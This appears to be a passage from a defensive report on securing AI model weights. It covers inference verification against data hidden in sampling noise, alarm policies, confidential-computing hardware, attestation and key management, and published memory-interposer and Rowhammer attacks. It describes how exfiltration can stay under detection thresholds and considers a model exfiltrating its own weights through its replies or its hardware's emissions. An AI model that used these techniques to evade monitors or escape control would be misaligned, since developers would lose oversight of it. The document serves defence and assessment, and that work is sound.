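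An attacker can choose freely among "cold", "mild" and "warm". If the servers are consistent enough to justify σ = 0.1, the verifier also flags "warm", leaving the attacker only "cold" and "mild".

About 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from the largest model in the study still got the worst possible score, so the researchers also checked each token's rank among the model's own scores, before the random numbers were applied. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it is near the top of that ranking, for example in the first eight places, and as "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

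### How much can still leak

An attacker choosing among A acceptable tokens can send at most log2 A bits at that position, so one acceptable token allows no data and two allow one bit. Summing this limit over all positions gives an upper limit on the data any attack can send without triggering the alarm, however it hides the data.

The researchers measured the ceiling on hidden data for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the output could be hidden data, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long.

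The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2, or 1 per cent, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2 per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If false flags occur independently, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at the lower rate, and about 99 per cent would at the higher rate.

The 200-fold slowdown also overstates the benefit of verification. It compares the ceiling of 0.08 bits per token with the most that a token could carry if the attacker sent gibberish, about 16 bits. Under the assumptions used earlier, an attacker who already has to write sensible text can hide perhaps 3.6 bits per token, so verification reduces the leak about 45-fold. That is still a substantial reduction, because at 10 Mbit/s and with fourfold compression, the 46-day theft would take 5.7 years.

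A mass-market service remains exposed. The largest model in the earlier estimate for Google generates about 5 × 10^11 tokens a day, which could hide 4 × 10^10 bits at 0.08 bits per token. An attacker who could read every answer would collect the 2 terabytes in 400 days, or in 40 days if the data were first compressed tenfold.

Verification also removes most of the weakness that compressing answers creates. If an attacker sends a piece of the weights in place of a compressed answer, it does not decode into the text the strong model would have produced with that seed. At 1.4 bits per token, verification cuts the share of traffic an attacker can use without being flagged from nearly all to about 6 per cent.

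Keeping the seed from the outside helper should reduce the leak further. For this case the paper proves a bound of about 0.02 bits per token, assuming that 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the attacker cannot search through many alternatives. Another formula, intended to be tighter, gives 0.86 bits per token with the same numbers, so a designer shouldn't rely on it as printed. It is still unclear how often an adversary could find prompts with more acceptable tokens.

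### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each developer to decide how many flags amount to an attack. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest policy, an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models. The alarm went off within 250 answers in 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams, because honest noise occasionally produced a mismatch on a lower-ranked token. It missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed, since that attacker always sent one of the model's top-ranked tokens, which the rule classes as suspicious at worst.

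Their alternative accumulates weak evidence over many answers. The developer first runs trusted traffic to find how often an honest answer contains a mismatch where the two leading totals were clearly apart. If that happens in at most a share q of honest answers, each new answer multiplies the evidence, which starts at 1, by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, from earlier answers only. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and its absence halves it. The monitor runs seven of these tests, each with a different definition of "clearly apart", and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. For honest traffic that resembles the trusted sample, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, no matter how long the monitor runs.

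When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected all 1,000 test streams on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can deviate only where two tokens are nearly tied and honest noise is common. The next table shows the share of these attacks that the monitor detected within 250 answers, at three rates of hidden data per token.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
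|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |

The two models in the lower rows are mixture-of-experts models. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches per token, so attacks were harder to distinguish from noise. Four models are too few to show that the design causes the extra mismatches, and the streams all reuse the same 250 test answers per setting. Monitoring for longer would catch some of the missed attacks, but not any that stay within the honest range.

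At 0.03 bits per token, the mass-market service above would lose the example weights in about three years, or in 105 days after tenfold compression. A service limited to 0.5 Mbit/s of ordinary text would take 1,200 years to lose them, or 120 with compression. Verification and a tight cap therefore work much better together than either does alone. Neither protects a 256-bit key, which at the same rate would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens.

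The attacks in this test also needed the API to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Anthropic's message format has no field for these probabilities, and Google marks its controls for them as deprecated in Gemini 3.x. Withholding them is an easy precaution, although an attacker could use a slower method that needs only the text.

### Reducing the noise

Less noise leaves an attacker less room to hide. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, a developer using fixed hardware and software can run programs that always add numbers in the same order, which lets the verifier demand an exact match. Checking is harder on mixed hardware. When they pooled honest results from two GPU types, a small change in how randomly Qwen3-30B-A3B chose its words became difficult to tell from noise.

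*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports exact recomputation across several NVIDIA GPU types by emulating one type in software on another. This worked with two widely used inference programs, provided that the developer had recorded the right information and the software avoided certain operations. If it also works on production systems, an attacker could no longer hide data in rounding noise, though the developer would still need trusted seeds, logs and checks.

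Some inference verification methods don't detect hidden data because they only compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A match shows that the model could have processed a text, but not that the sampler chose its words correctly. Cryptographic proofs would be stronger, but one system that *DiFR* cites needs about 2,600 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Calibration also has to match the deployed model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested DiFR's scoring method on models trained to turn malicious when compressed to 4 bits, using the full-precision version as the reference. The method wrongly flagged even honest 4-bit versions, so a developer that serves compressed weights should verify against the same compressed version. Verification should also account for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large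 one to approve. Some variants accept any sufficiently likely draft, which gives an attacker more tokens to choose from.

### The trusted machine and its copy of the weights

Recomputing answers requires a second complete copy of the weights. For the example model, the verification server needs about 14 accelerators with 200 gigabytes each. An attacker who takes over the verification server can steal that copy and approve every answer from the inference server.

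Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues argue that this machine is easier to protect because it doesn't have to be fast or reachable by customers. It can run simple code that rarely changes, under a separate team, on a network with almost no connection to the rest. It can also send out very little data, since 12,460 yes-or-no verdicts fit into 1.6 kilobytes. If the developer discovers a break-in, it can verify past answers with code from before the attack. A shared weakness undermines these protections, because two machines that install the same tampered update will produce matching results.

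The verifier must also use the approved weights. If an attacker alters the weights in a store that both machines load from, the altered model's answers will pass. The developer should record a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version and have the verifier check the weights against it before loading them.

Verification does not detect a model that hides data in its own answers. According to the paper, the method catches departures from the model's normal behaviour, and text that the model really generated will match when the verifier recomputes it. Suppose a model working as an agent reads part of the weights file with a tool and encodes it in its reply. The logged input includes what it read and the sampler has worked correctly, so every token passes. To guard against self-exfiltration, the developer has to keep the weights out of reach of the agent's tools and rely on the egress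 limit for whatever gets through.

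## Hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights

Protected hardware is meant to stop an attacker from reading the weights, whereas an egress limit slows down an attacker who can already read them. Banks have long used hardware security modules (HSMs) to protect their keys, but those keys are at most a few thousand bits long, far smaller than a frontier model's weights.

### What an ordinary HSM does

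A hardware security module (HSM) is a card or box with a processor, a small memory for keys and a short list of commands. A server can send it the hash of a document and get back a signature, or send it an encrypted data key and get back the decrypted one. No command returns the HSM's master key in readable form. Someone who takes over the server can request signatures, but only until the staff lock them out.

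The case has to withstand people with tools. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices, has four levels of security and, according to NIST, also covers their software, authentication and self-tests. An overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) gives the physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
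| 3 | A strong case or coating that resists probing, and a response when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope around the whole module that detects tampering and responds, plus defences against abnormal temperatures or voltages and deliberately induced errors |

The usual response to tampering is to erase the keys, which takes almost no time because they are so small.

### Why a model does not fit

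The example model's weights are about 60 billion times the size of a 256-bit key. They fill the memory of about 14 accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results while the model generates text. A device that protected the model the way an HSM protects a key would have to enclose all the chips and the links between them, or protect each chip separately and encrypt the links.

Inference software is also far larger than the software on an HSM and changes more often. An HSM runs a small program that a laboratory can examine once and that then stays the same for years. Inference software contains large libraries, and developers keep rewriting it to make models run faster. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, suggests that the part that only loads and runs models can be general enough to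 serve many of them and might not need frequent changes.

### The device RAND proposed

RAND's HSM-like device would hold the weights themselves, and not only the key to them. RAND's rules determine how the device should respond to each request:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| A prompt | The model's answer, after a computing time that doesn't depend on the weights' values |
| Training examples, with settings from a permitted range | The device updates the weights internally |
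| A training formula the user has written | Refused |
| A weight, a layer or the encryption key | Refused, because the device has no such function |
| A copy of the weights for a second device | Undecided |
| Synchronisation with other chips during training | Undecided |

The third row concerns training, which adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number calculated from the model's output by a formula. If users can write the formula and see the result, they can write one that returns the first weight, then another that returns the second, and so on. RAND therefore wants the permitted formulas to be so limited that nobody could extract the weights even with all the requests a device will receive in its lifetime. The hardware has to enforce this limit, because an attacker might get a malicious program signed.

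If the device can't perform the original training, the developer trains the model on a completely isolated network and loads the weights into the device there. The device is the only storage allowed to leave that network. At SL5, RAND rules out any way of recovering a lost key, so a developer needs several devices, or a copy on the isolated network, in case a false tamper alarm wipes a device.

RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", a level that doesn't exist. A buyer should specify Level 4 and follow RAND's advice to consult national security agencies, since meeting the standard may not be enough.

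RAND considers this approach far more robust than its other proposals, citing the precedent of the keys that verify websites. That precedent is good evidence for a narrow interface but weaker evidence that anyone can build the device, because those keys are tiny and the operations on them rarely change. RAND's August 2026 data-centre design applies some of the same ideas to a whole building, with strict partitioning and data diodes.

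### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing, the nearest existing technology, doesn't compute on encrypted numbers, a technique that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider too immature for inference on this scale. The chips decrypt the weights, but only inside the protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, or TEE. With the links between accelerators added, the design in the paper works as follows:

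1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key held by a key service. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts up. Before each stage of the start-up runs the next, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of that stage's code. The hardware combines the hashes into one measurement. This is called measured boot.
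3. The server opens a protected area and starts a program there that can load and run models. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. This is the attestation.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those the developer has approved. If both are right, it encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
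6. The program decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights, all inside the protected area.
7. The weights travel to the accelerators over an encrypted connection. The accelerators exchange intermediate results over encrypted links, and only the model's answers leave.

In step 2, if m is the measurement so far, c the code of the next stage and H the hash function, the hardware replaces m with

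H(m ‖ H(c)),

where ‖ means joining two strings of bits. Changing one byte at any stage, or the order of the stages, gives a completely different final value. In step 5, the server's operator has to relay the reply and can record it, but can't open it, because the private key exists only in the protected memory.

In step 1, the developer has to encrypt the 2-terabyte file in at least 30 pieces, because AES-GCM, a common cipher for this purpose, can safely encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation. The developer must also never reuse a starting value under the same key.

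Designs differ most in step 7. In the strictest design, the accelerator obtains the key itself, and the host processor only passes along data it can't read. In the second, a protected area of the host processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. A third design attaches an ordinary accelerator to the host's protected area, so the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

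### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that genuine hardware has loaded a particular program, provided nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. It doesn't prove that the program is safe. The key service will release the decryption key even to a program that sends the weights to an outsider, if someone has put that program's measurement on the approved list.

The developer therefore has to audit the source code and show that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and get identical files. If the build isn't reproducible, specialists can compare the finished program with the source, but this is slower. The machines and tools that build the program need protection too. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk about a build process that downloaded tools for protected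 programs over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network could have replaced them.

Even a sound program may have bugs, and it has to read prompts from strangers and network replies that an attacker on the host can forge. A bug in the code that reads either could let an attacker run commands inside the protected area. Debug mode also exposes the protected area by letting engineers look inside while it runs, so the key service must refuse any server that has debug mode switched on.

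When a model works as an agent, where its tools run matters most. The protected area keeps tools on the host or another machine away from the weights, even if the agent gains administrator rights. If the tools run inside the protected area, it no longer separates the agent from the weights, but attestation still succeeds.

### What NVIDIA's chips protect

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing when paired with a processor that has its own protected area. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a complete design. Each program runs in a small protected virtual machine, and a key service releases the model's key after checking the machine's attestation. The design treats the host's operating system and administrators as untrusted and keeps them from reading the weights in memory, but they can still shut the service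 down. It doesn't protect against flaws in the inference program, and applications have to secure their own network connections and storage.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators. The server encrypts data copied between processor and accelerator, the commands the processor sends, and the traffic between accelerators. It also switches off the accelerators' fine-grained timers and profiling tools because they could reveal protected data, so engineers lose the tools they normally use to find out why a model runs slowly.

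Asad and Grunseid write that the weights also stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory, but the only encryption they describe is on links. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. It is safer to assume that access controls, not encryption, protect the weights once they are on the accelerator. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, so this hardware alone doesn't meet RAND's SL4 condition that the protected area withstand them.

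Blackwell also depends on the host more than the SL5 draft allows. The draft calls for the accelerator to block the host's access to accelerator memory by itself, with settings that the host can't override. The accelerator should also keep its keys in a separate secure component and check the identity of other accelerators without the host's help. Blackwell relies on the host processor's protected area to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks Intel's or AMD's protection doesn't need to break NVIDIA's.

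### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same machine, with confidential computing on and off.

| Setup | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four accelerators sharing one model | About 1.5% |
| Eight accelerators sharing one model | About 3% |
| Eight accelerators, training | 10–13% |
| One accelerator, software as shipped | 35–39% |

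The gap between the first and last rows arises mainly because the processor sends the accelerator many small commands for every token, and encryption raises the overhead of each from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program with 181 commands per step, a step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, a step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

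The explanation is incomplete, because the extra 12 microseconds per command, multiplied by 181, account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added. The remedy still worked. A developer that needs 1,000 accelerators without protection would have to buy about 30 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss, or about 540 more for a 35 per cent loss.

Encrypting traffic between accelerators causes a separate slowdown, which bundling commands doesn't reduce. The slowdown is small when the chips spend most of their time computing and larger when they mostly exchange results, as in training. Splitting a model over fewer chips reduces it. A model with 229 billion parameters ran on four accelerators at 94 per cent of the speed it reached on eight, and encryption slowed it only half as much.

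These measurements don't quite cover a model as large as the example. With the earlier margin for working memory, the model needs 2,700 gigabytes, or 15 B200s with 183 usable gigabytes each. That takes two servers, and Asad and Grunseid measured only traffic within one. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on eight accelerators. Asad and Grunseid also didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, though their transfer rate suggests that loading is quick. At about 10 gigabytes per second per accelerator, 15 accelerators could load the model's 2 terabytes in about 13 seconds.

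Employees of Confidential.ai wrote the paper, and the company presumably benefits from reporting a small slowdown. But the paired tests are a sound method, the paper reports bad results along with good ones, and it says that NVIDIA has independently reported a similarly small slowdown. Speed is no longer a strong argument against protecting inference, at least on a single server with well-tuned software. The tests assumed that the system was secure.

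### Trusting less of the machine

Even when only approved code can run, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations to get the weights out. Suppose one operation copies a block of numbers into a buffer and another sends a buffer's contents to the host as an answer. Both are necessary and have valid signatures, but running the first on the weights and then the second on the same buffer leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in two approaches.

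Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design named after Huawei's Ascend accelerators, does not require trust in the host processor, so a flaw in that processor's protected area would not expose the weights. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach. Its firmware also attests the sequence of tasks, so a remote party can check the order of the operations as well as the operations themselves. For example, the device would reject a sequence that went directly from the copying step to the sending step. Only the accelerator's manufacturer can turn the design into a product, because the accelerator has to support these features. The SL5 draft warns that such features take years to develop and that customers have to request them while the chip is still being designed.

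A developer can pursue the other approach without the manufacturer's help. Programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels, and engineers often fuse several into one so that intermediate results don't have to go through memory. The developer could allow only a small set of fused kernels, after verifying that none of them can leak the weights, alone or in any combination. Fusing means fewer, larger steps, and so fewer combinations to check. This approach is less flexible, because the developer has to verify the kernels again for every new model design or speed improvement.

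| | NVIDIA Blackwell | Ascend-CC | Verified fused kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the host processor's protected area | Yes | No | Depends on the hardware beneath |
| Prevents composition attacks | No | Checks the order of tasks | Yes, if the verification is right |
| Needs new hardware | No | Yes | No |
| Main burden on the developer | Configuring and auditing the software | Persuading a manufacturer | Verifying again after each change |

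The two approaches address different weaknesses and could work together. Verified kernels are the more realistic step for a developer that already owns Blackwell systems, but the developer would still depend on the host processor.

### A standard for weights on other people's machines

A customer may insist on running a model in its own building or in a cloud in its own country. The developer then needs to release the weights' decryption key under conditions that both sides can check. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and a public test suite.

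The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, then returns an attestation that includes the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for transport. Because the challenge is new each time, an old attestation can't be reused. The broker provides the weights' key, encrypted for that one launch, only if everything matches and no certificate has been revoked.

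The developer can withdraw access later, but only by having the broker refuse future requests for the key. This stops a machine that has to request the key again, but it doesn't affect a copy of the weights that someone has already taken out of the protected area.

All 91 cases in the public test suite pass. They check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates but do not test the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs both the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The passing tests therefore show that the software makes the right decision on valid and invalid test data, but nothing about the customer's hardware.

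OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company and from machines other than the ones a customer will use. A developer should repeat the test on the actual hardware before sending any weights. Even then, as Help Net Security points out, the broker can't distinguish a valid signature made by the chip from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key.

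### Protecting the key

An attacker who already has the encrypted weights only needs to get a 256-bit key past the egress limit. Changing the key afterwards protects new copies but not the stolen one. The encrypted weights therefore belong behind the same egress limit as the unencrypted ones, not in ordinary cloud storage.

An ordinary HSM can hold the master key, which is small enough to fit, but this protects the weights only if the attestation is checked before the HSM releases the data key. If software outside the HSM does the checking, an attacker who controls that software can skip it. The attacker then needs only one request, because the data key decrypts the whole file, whereas misusing a signing key held in an HSM takes a new request for every signature. The check should therefore run inside the HSM or in a protected area of its own.

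Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Simple, and often able to check attestations already | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, can get the key released |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud provider can't change the rules | The developer has to build the service securely and connect it over an outside network |
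| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves it | Hard to build, and some products have no lasting storage there, so the service can never shut down |

RAND's SL4 conditions effectively require the last of these, because the key must be created and kept inside the protected area. Many commercial designs use one of the others.

With the cloud provider's service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can decrypt the weights without breaking any hardware. They can find the encrypted weights, look up which key they use, and add themselves to the list of those allowed to decrypt. A model could try the same with access tokens like those that OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026. The right to edit the rules for releasing the key should therefore be protected as strongly as the key itself. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve operations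 on such keys, with cryptography enforcing this where possible. For example, the developer can give one person a random 256-bit number A and another the number B = K ⊕ A, where K is the key and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. Combining them as A ⊕ B recovers K, but neither number alone reveals anything about it.

An attacker can also use an old inference program to get the weights. Suppose the developer replaces a program after finding a flaw in it, but leaves the old program's measurement on the approved list. An attacker can start the old program on genuine hardware, pass the attestation because its measurement is still approved, receive the key and then use the flaw to read the weights. The developer has to remove the measurement from the list on the day it retires the program.

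Servers need the key only when they load the model, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected the rest of the time if the model is particularly dangerous. They also recommend logging every key release and not using one key for too many copies of the model. With a separate key for each site, a stolen key would expose only the copies at that site.

### What an assessor should ask to see

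Certificates and diagrams show what the developer intended, but most of the weaknesses above are in the configuration. An assessor should therefore also ask to see the system tested with requests it must refuse.

| Ask for | It should show | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The HSM's certificate | FIPS 140-3, the required level, and the same firmware version as the installed device | A certificate under FIPS 140-2, whose certificates all became historical in September 2026 |
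| The approved measurements | One entry for each program in use | Entries for retired programs or debug versions |
| A key request from a program with one changed byte, then one with a replayed attestation | Two refusals and two alarms | A key, or a refusal that nobody notices |
| A list of everyone who can edit the release rules | Few names, and two approvals for each change | One administrator account that can do it alone |
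| The program built again by an outside party | The same measurement | A difference that the developer can't explain |
| A report from each accelerator | Confidential mode and link encryption switched on | A chip that still offers profiling tools |
| An attempt to read the weights from the host with full administrator rights | Nothing readable | Any recognisable part of the weights |
| The log of key releases | One release for each time a server loaded the model | More releases than loadings |
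| An inventory of copies made before encryption | Proof that the developer has destroyed them or keeps them under equal protection | Saved training versions on ordinary storage |

On the first row, Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* says existing systems may keep their older modules for now, but buyers should plan new systems around FIPS 140-3.

The risk in the last row is the easiest to overlook because confidential inference begins with a finished model, which was usually trained on unprotected machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise either destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready or training the model inside a protected area as well. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of protected training at 10 to 13 per cent.

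## Attacks on protected hardware and the gaps that remain

A protected area keeps the weights secret only as long as nobody can read its memory or forge its attestations. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD servers that did one or both. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and less than 50 euros for one of the attacks.

### Reading a server's memory

The three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so only ciphertext reaches the interposer. But as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, work out what some of them represent, and recover a secret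 without breaking the cipher.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM also makes several addresses point to the same place in memory. According to Intel, this gave the researchers read and write access to memory protected by SGX, one of Intel's two kinds of protected area.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their attack works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, while the other two attacks work only on the older DDR4. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the set-up fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system.

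Other attacks need no equipment. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring cells over and over, to let an attacker who can run code on a GPU read the memory of other programs on it. The researchers repeatedly recovered cryptographic keys that stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. Copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds, too slow to capture such keys, but model weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs. CyberInsider reports that the attack also gave administrator rights on the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a similar attack, GeForge, on a consumer card. These demonstrations used desktop and workstation cards, which have a different type of memory from data-centre accelerators, so they do not show that an H100 or B200 in confidential mode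 is vulnerable.

| Attack | Access and equipment | What it recovered | Vendor's answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory slot; under 50 euros | Protected data; can also reach Intel attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope | Guarded machines; Intel's integrity mode on newer chips |
| WireTap | Memory slot; under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope | Guarded machines; a list of trusted ones |
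| TEE.fail | Memory slot and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestations; signing keys from an AMD protected machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope; NVIDIA: physical controls reduce the risk | Location checks; a list of approved processors |
| GPUBreach | Code running on the GPU; no equipment | Other programs' keys and data, then control of the host | NVIDIA: may update its Rowhammer advisory | Only signed code on the accelerator |
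| TDXRay, SNPeek | Control of the host; no equipment | Which parts of memory a protected program uses | AMD: known and out of scope | Code whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel's integrity mode detects altered data, so it helps against Battering RAM but not against attacks that only read data, such as TEE.fail. TEE.fail worked on the 5th-generation Xeon processors that offer this mode.

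### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one broken machine

An attacker who breaks into one server's protected memory gets what that server is processing. The example model needs at least two servers to run, so the attacker gets only part of the weights and has to copy that part while the server is in use.

An attacker can use a stolen attestation key on any computer. Intel certifies one of these keys in each of its processors, and the machine uses it to sign statements about what it is running. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, after observing a single signing operation. They could then sign false statements that any program they chose was running inside a protected area. A key service that accepted such a statement would release the data key, which decrypts all 2 terabytes. Goodin adds that once the attacker has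 the attestation key, the device never has to go back into the server.

If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a suitable server, extract its key in private and use that key against a data centre they have never entered. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

NVIDIA's attestation had a related weakness. According to Goodin, its reports do not identify the protected virtual machine a GPU belongs to, so an attacker can present a report from a GPU elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues ran a language model's chat interface without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check.

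The most practical remedy is a list of approved machines. A frontier developer knows which servers it owns or rents, so its key service can refuse all others, even those that present a perfect attestation. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own hardware. With such a list in place, an attacker has to reach one of the listed servers. An assessor can test the list by checking that the key service refuses both a genuine server that isn't on it and a listed server that presents another machine's GPU report.

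### Physical attack is outside the vendors' threat models

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude people with physical access from their threat models, which define the attackers a product should stop. Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited protection against such people reading data and none against them altering or replaying it, so it does not plan to list the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks as vulnerabilities. AMD plans no fix for the TEE.fail attack, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD provides updates for another physical attack that it also considers out of scope. That attack relied on a flaw in firmware, which AMD can replace, whereas the memory encryption is built into the silicon.

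Customers could easily miss these exclusions. Goodin found NVIDIA claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers" and Anthropic writing that the protected area "includes protections against physical attacks". A developer should therefore rely on the published threat model rather than the product page.

The exclusion is defensible for a developer's own data centre, where guards and locked racks make it much harder to install an interposer. The exclusion is much harder to defend on a customer's premises, where a protected area stops a remote intruder but not a host willing to spend $1,000. Government pressure is a problem even in a good commercial data centre. Goodin raises the possibility that a state could order a cloud provider to attack its own machines.

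The accelerator may be harder to tap than the server's main memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted even in confidential mode, but that memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, with no slot for an interposer. According to the paper, the next generation is expected to encrypt this memory. Outsiders cannot easily check how well NVIDIA's GPU protection works, so a lack of published attacks on it is weak evidence that it is strong. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) describes a proprietary system with many separate data paths between the CPU and GPU, which widen the attack surface.

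### What side channels reveal

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as how long a program takes, how much power it uses or which parts of memory it reads. Encryption hides the data but not these signals. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets host software track a protected Intel machine's memory use down to a single cache line, typically 64 bytes. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for AMD's protected machines. AMD says some features of its newer Zen 5 processors address this kind of leak, but it still excludes these techniques from its threat model.

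Attackers can also measure power use without a probe, as PLATYPUS, an earlier attack on ordinary processors, did in software. Two 2026 papers deal with machines that have several accelerators. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* is about timing signals between GPUs that share a host's memory, and *PAGE404* is about attacks on GPU isolation through the hardware that moves memory pages.

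These signals threaten keys and prompts more than they threaten the weights. An ordinary model reads all its weights in the same order for every token, so the access pattern reveals little about their values. A mixture-of-experts model reads different weights for different text, which reveals something about the prompt. The size of the weights also helps protect them, as it does against leaks through message timing. Even an error-free side channel leaking a megabit per second would need 185 days to reveal them all. However, Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

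The usual defence is constant-time code, which takes the same time and reads the same memory whatever the secret is. It protects against attackers who observe timing or memory access patterns, but not against those who can see the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a constant-time program on an AMD server. According to Goodin, they suggested pairing each 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption, so that the ciphertext never repeats. This doubles the memory the data needs, which matters little for keys but a lot for large amounts of data.

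Electromagnetic emissions are also a side channel. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send data to a nearby receiver. Their SL5 draft calls for shielded racks around systems that hold the weights, with 100 decibels of attenuation, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

### Composition attacks

Composition attacks, which chain approved operations into a leak, can also exploit ordinary research tools. Suppose researchers may run one layer of the model on numbers they choose and export the output for analysis. Much of a layer is a table of weights W that turns an input x into Wx. If x has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of W. Repeating this for each position can recover the whole table, even though neither operation gives out weights in normal use.

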